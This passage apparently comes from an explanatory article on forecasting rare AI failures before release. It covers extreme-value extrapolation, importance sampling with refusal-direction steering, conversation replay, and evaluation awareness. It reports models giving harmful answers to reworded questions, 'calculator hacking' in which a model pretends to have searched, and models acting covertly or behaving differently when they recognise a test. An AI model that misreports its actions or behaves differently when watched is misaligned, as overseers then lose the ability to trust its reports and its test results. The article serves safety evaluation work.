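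Jones and colleagues get more out of a clean test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They start by estimating the elicitation probability p of every test query, then convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from −2.6 when p is one in a million to −1.5 at 1% and 0.4 at 50%. Next they take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries that score above ψ) = a·ψ + b

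Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three standard patterns, one of which, the Gumbel, gives a straight line on this scale. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, Jones and colleagues extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds and convert that score back to a probability.

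In an invented test of 1,000 queries, suppose the line shows that one query in 100 has a p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01%. Each further tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −log p by two-thirds:

| One query in | Has an elicitation probability of at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |
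| 1,000,000 | 6.5% |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no failures. But the forecast is that a million deployment queries will include one with about a 1 in 15 chance of getting a harmful answer each time it is asked.

The same line can predict how many queries will have a failure probability above a chosen level, such as 50%. It can also predict the chance of at least one failure when users send every query once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the failure probabilities of the individual queries. That chance can be high even if no single query is very likely to fail.

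To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for instructions on making each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models from 2024 and their pretrained versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safe. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

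The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% were typically off by a factor of 3,000 or more. Many of these errors concern tiny probabilities, though, because Jones and colleagues measured how likely the model was to write one exact harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key word. The average error there was about 1.5-fold.

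None of these forecasts covered more than a thousandfold increase in queries. Forecasting from a thousand test queries to a billion a day covers a millionfold increase, so it assumes the line stays straight for twice as many powers of ten.

### Making failures common in order to count them

Another way to measure a rare failure is to change the model so that it fails often, count the failures, and correct for the change. Angell and colleagues do this by steering. They partly remove the direction in the model's activations that leads it to refuse, sample answers from the steered model, and give each harmful answer a weight:

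weight = (probability of this answer from the original model) / (probability of this answer from the steered model)

Importance sampling estimates a model's failure rate using answers from a version steered towards harmful behaviour. Each harmful answer is weighted by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the steered version. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the samples is the estimate. Suppose 50 of 500 steered answers are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely than the steered version to write each of them. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 0.01%. At that rate, sampling the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of showing no failures.

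Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. If the steering is too weak, harmful answers stay rare. If it is too strong, most of the harmful answers are ones the original model would hardly ever write, so the estimate depends on a few answers with large weights. They reduced this problem partly by steering only the first part of an answer and letting the original model finish it.

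The method needs access to the model's weights and a reliable judge. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions, with models that do not reason before answering.

They also used it to show that a model's behaviour on one wording of a question is a poor guide to its behaviour on others. They had another model reword 309 harmful questions in 25 ways each, without jailbreak tricks. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about one in eight million as originally worded and 28% in the worst rewording. The smaller figure is too low to check easily by direct sampling, but direct sampling also showed a large effect. In a subset of 100 questions, sampling 100 answers to each wording produced at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original questions and 61% of their worst rewordings.

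Reichherzer and colleagues' method works on failures that fine-tuning has made rarer. It compares the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible next token, then pushes them the opposite way:

log p_α = log p_original + α·(log p_original − log p_fine-tuned) + constant

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Higher values exaggerate whatever the fine-tuning suppressed. Reichherzer and colleagues measure the failure rate at one high value of α, use the token probabilities of the failed answers to calculate how fast the logarithm of the rate changes with α, and extrapolate that logarithm in a straight line to 0 and −1. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 runs failed at an α of 4.5. They also calculate an importance-sampling estimate from the same runs. Across 41 tests, 37 of their estimates were within a factor of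 three of direct measurements. With about 1,000 graded runs, they could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

This method depends on the shape of the dose-response curve. At the low end of a sigmoid, the rate grows almost exponentially, so the logarithm of the rate is close to a straight line. If the rate stayed flat until some threshold, a line fitted to doses above it would miss the flat part. In the password example, a line through four high doses came within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rates for both models. This is modest evidence against a threshold for this kind of push, but the researchers attribute the match partly to luck, and the formula guarantees that the log-odds between any two next tokens change linearly with α.

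For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search through activations instead of text. They estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's top choice. They start with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs and score each by how close the token's logit is to the highest logit. They keep roughly the best 40%, copy these to restore the number to 2,000, and make small random changes that never lower a score below the new cut-off. They repeat this until the token has the highest logit, then multiply the shares kept in each round. For example, fifteen rounds at 40% imply a probability of about one in a million.

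The researchers tested this on probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for actual inputs often found none that worked, so they estimated zero. The activation method largely avoided this problem, but its estimates for some tokens were far too low, apparently because the researchers' statistical description of the activations was inaccurate. Repeated runs gave nearly the same answer for the same token, so agreement between runs was not evidence that the estimate was right.

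Parulekar and Liu's method also took 300 to 400 times as long as a rival activation method. The rival method tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities, which a developer worried about catastrophe might prefer. The test models had only one to four layers, and the "failure" was a single token, so neither method is close to estimating how often an agent commits fraud.

### Replaying real conversations

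A precise estimate is of little use if the test prompts are unlike real ones. Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies, and the researchers used these rates as their forecast. After release, they ran the same graders on the new model's real conversations. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after its release but before looking at its real rates, and made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

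OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5-fold, with occasional errors of around tenfold. The full paper includes a larger error for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

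The researchers compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first used difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and the second assumed each rate would be the same as the previous model's.

| Comparison | Rates that changed at least 1.5-fold | All rates |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction of change: simulation | 12 of 13 (92%) | 20 of 27 (74%) |
| Right direction of change: difficult prompts | 7 of 13 (54%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
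| Simulation closer than assuming no change, GPT-5.4 | 8 of 11 | 11 of 20 |

The middle column overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change. Across all 20 categories, the simulation was not significantly better than assuming no change. The difficult prompts were also at an unusual disadvantage, because three of their six misses in the middle column concerned extremism, where they had drawn no unsafe answers from any model and so predicted no change.

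Williams and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, caused by changes in what users were asking. This is good evidence that the mix of ordinary ChatGPT conversations did not change much between these releases. It is weaker evidence about other uses, because the forecasts left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The researchers also warn against assuming that the method would still work if models' abilities changed suddenly.

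Forecasts were less accurate when the researchers replayed older conversations. The average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT data. Outside auditors, who have no access to private conversations, could still use WildChat for rough estimates.

Replaying conversations cannot reliably detect very rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

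### When the mix of situations changes

Scaling up any of these estimates assumes that deployment will contain the same kinds of situation as the test, in the same proportions. The overall failure rate is each situation's share of uses multiplied by its failure rate, added up over all the situations. Suppose that 99% of uses have a failure rate of 0.1% and the other 1% have a rate of 20%:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.099% + 0.2% ≈ 0.3%

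The rare situations make up 1% of uses but account for two-thirds of the failures. If their share rises to 2%, the overall failure rate rises to 0.5%, and at 5% it reaches 1.1%, even though the model has not changed.

A test can miss all of these situations. A random set of 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of them. If it includes none, running each prompt 10,000 times would give a precise estimate of 0.1%, a third of the true rate.

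The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues has the same weakness. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, prove that the method can badly underestimate risk when the test lacks a rare kind of input that deployment contains. They also tested it on real users' prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, predicting the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. It was about 60 times too low in one example, which they chose to show a large error.

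In that example, the 250 test prompts and the 2,050 deployment prompts were a random split of the same set, so the forecast could fail without a change in the mix of prompts. A kind of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the total has a 22% chance of appearing among 250 prompts and an 87% chance among 2,050.

Schwarzer and Niekum suggest changing the model so that its risks are easier to forecast. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly use a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest risks in a large set. They train the model to reduce the forecast error, allowing only changes that make individual prompts less risky. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new prompts. The large set must already include the rare kinds of prompt, so the training offers no obvious protection against kinds that nobody has collected.

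A steep dose-response curve makes the problem worse. Situations are often risky because the push in them (the dose) is unusually strong, as in a very long conversation full of bad examples. The developer then has to know the dose as well as how common the situations are. The next table uses the same 99% and 1%, but the dose in the rare situations differs by one unit from what the developer expected. Each unit adds 0.2 to the log-odds on the gentle curve and 2 on the steep one.

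| Dose in the rare 1% | Overall rate, gentle curve | Overall rate, steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| One unit lower than expected | 0.27% | 0.13% |
| As expected | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| One unit higher than expected | 0.33% | 0.75% |

The mistake has little effect on the number of failures if the curve is gentle, but if the curve is steep, a slightly stronger push in 1% of uses multiplies total failures by two and a half.

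Developers can reduce this risk by testing the rare situations separately. A thousand runs in those situations would measure a 20% failure rate to within about 2.5 percentage points, which is an error of 0.025 points in the overall rate. If the rare situations later made up a different share of uses, the developer could recalculate the total without new tests. But this works only for situations the developer has thought of. It would have missed the misbehaviour of the fine-tuned models that misbehaved only when a prompt resembled their training data, unless somebody had known to try such prompts. Attackers also deliberately change the mix of situations, for example by repeating one promising request thousands of times.

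### When the model can tell it is being tested

Tests also differ from real use in that a model can often recognise them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 99–100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations.

Suppose a model misbehaves 0.1% of the time when it classifies a situation as a test and 1% of the time when it does not. If it correctly classifies 99% of tests and misclassifies 5% of real uses as tests, it will misbehave 0.11% of the time in testing and 0.96% of the time in deployment, almost nine times as often. More test runs would make the estimate of the testing rate more precise, but would not bring it closer to the deployment rate.

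It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that mention being tested often behave more safely, and adding or removing such remarks in a model's written reasoning changes how often it acts covertly. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks had little effect on behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might behave badly in a simulation because it can tell that its actions have no consequences, so a test could also overstate how often it would do so in deployment. A developer therefore can't correct a test result by multiplying it by a standard factor.

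How often a model mentions being tested is also a poor measure of how often it can tell that it is being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after the fact, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. This weakens the reassurance from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of the report's safety evaluations as in deployment.

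Replaying real conversations avoids much of the problem, since GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones. But this method cannot be used for the most dangerous tasks, because there are no real conversations to replay. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably do not yet do, so the task itself may reveal that it is a test.
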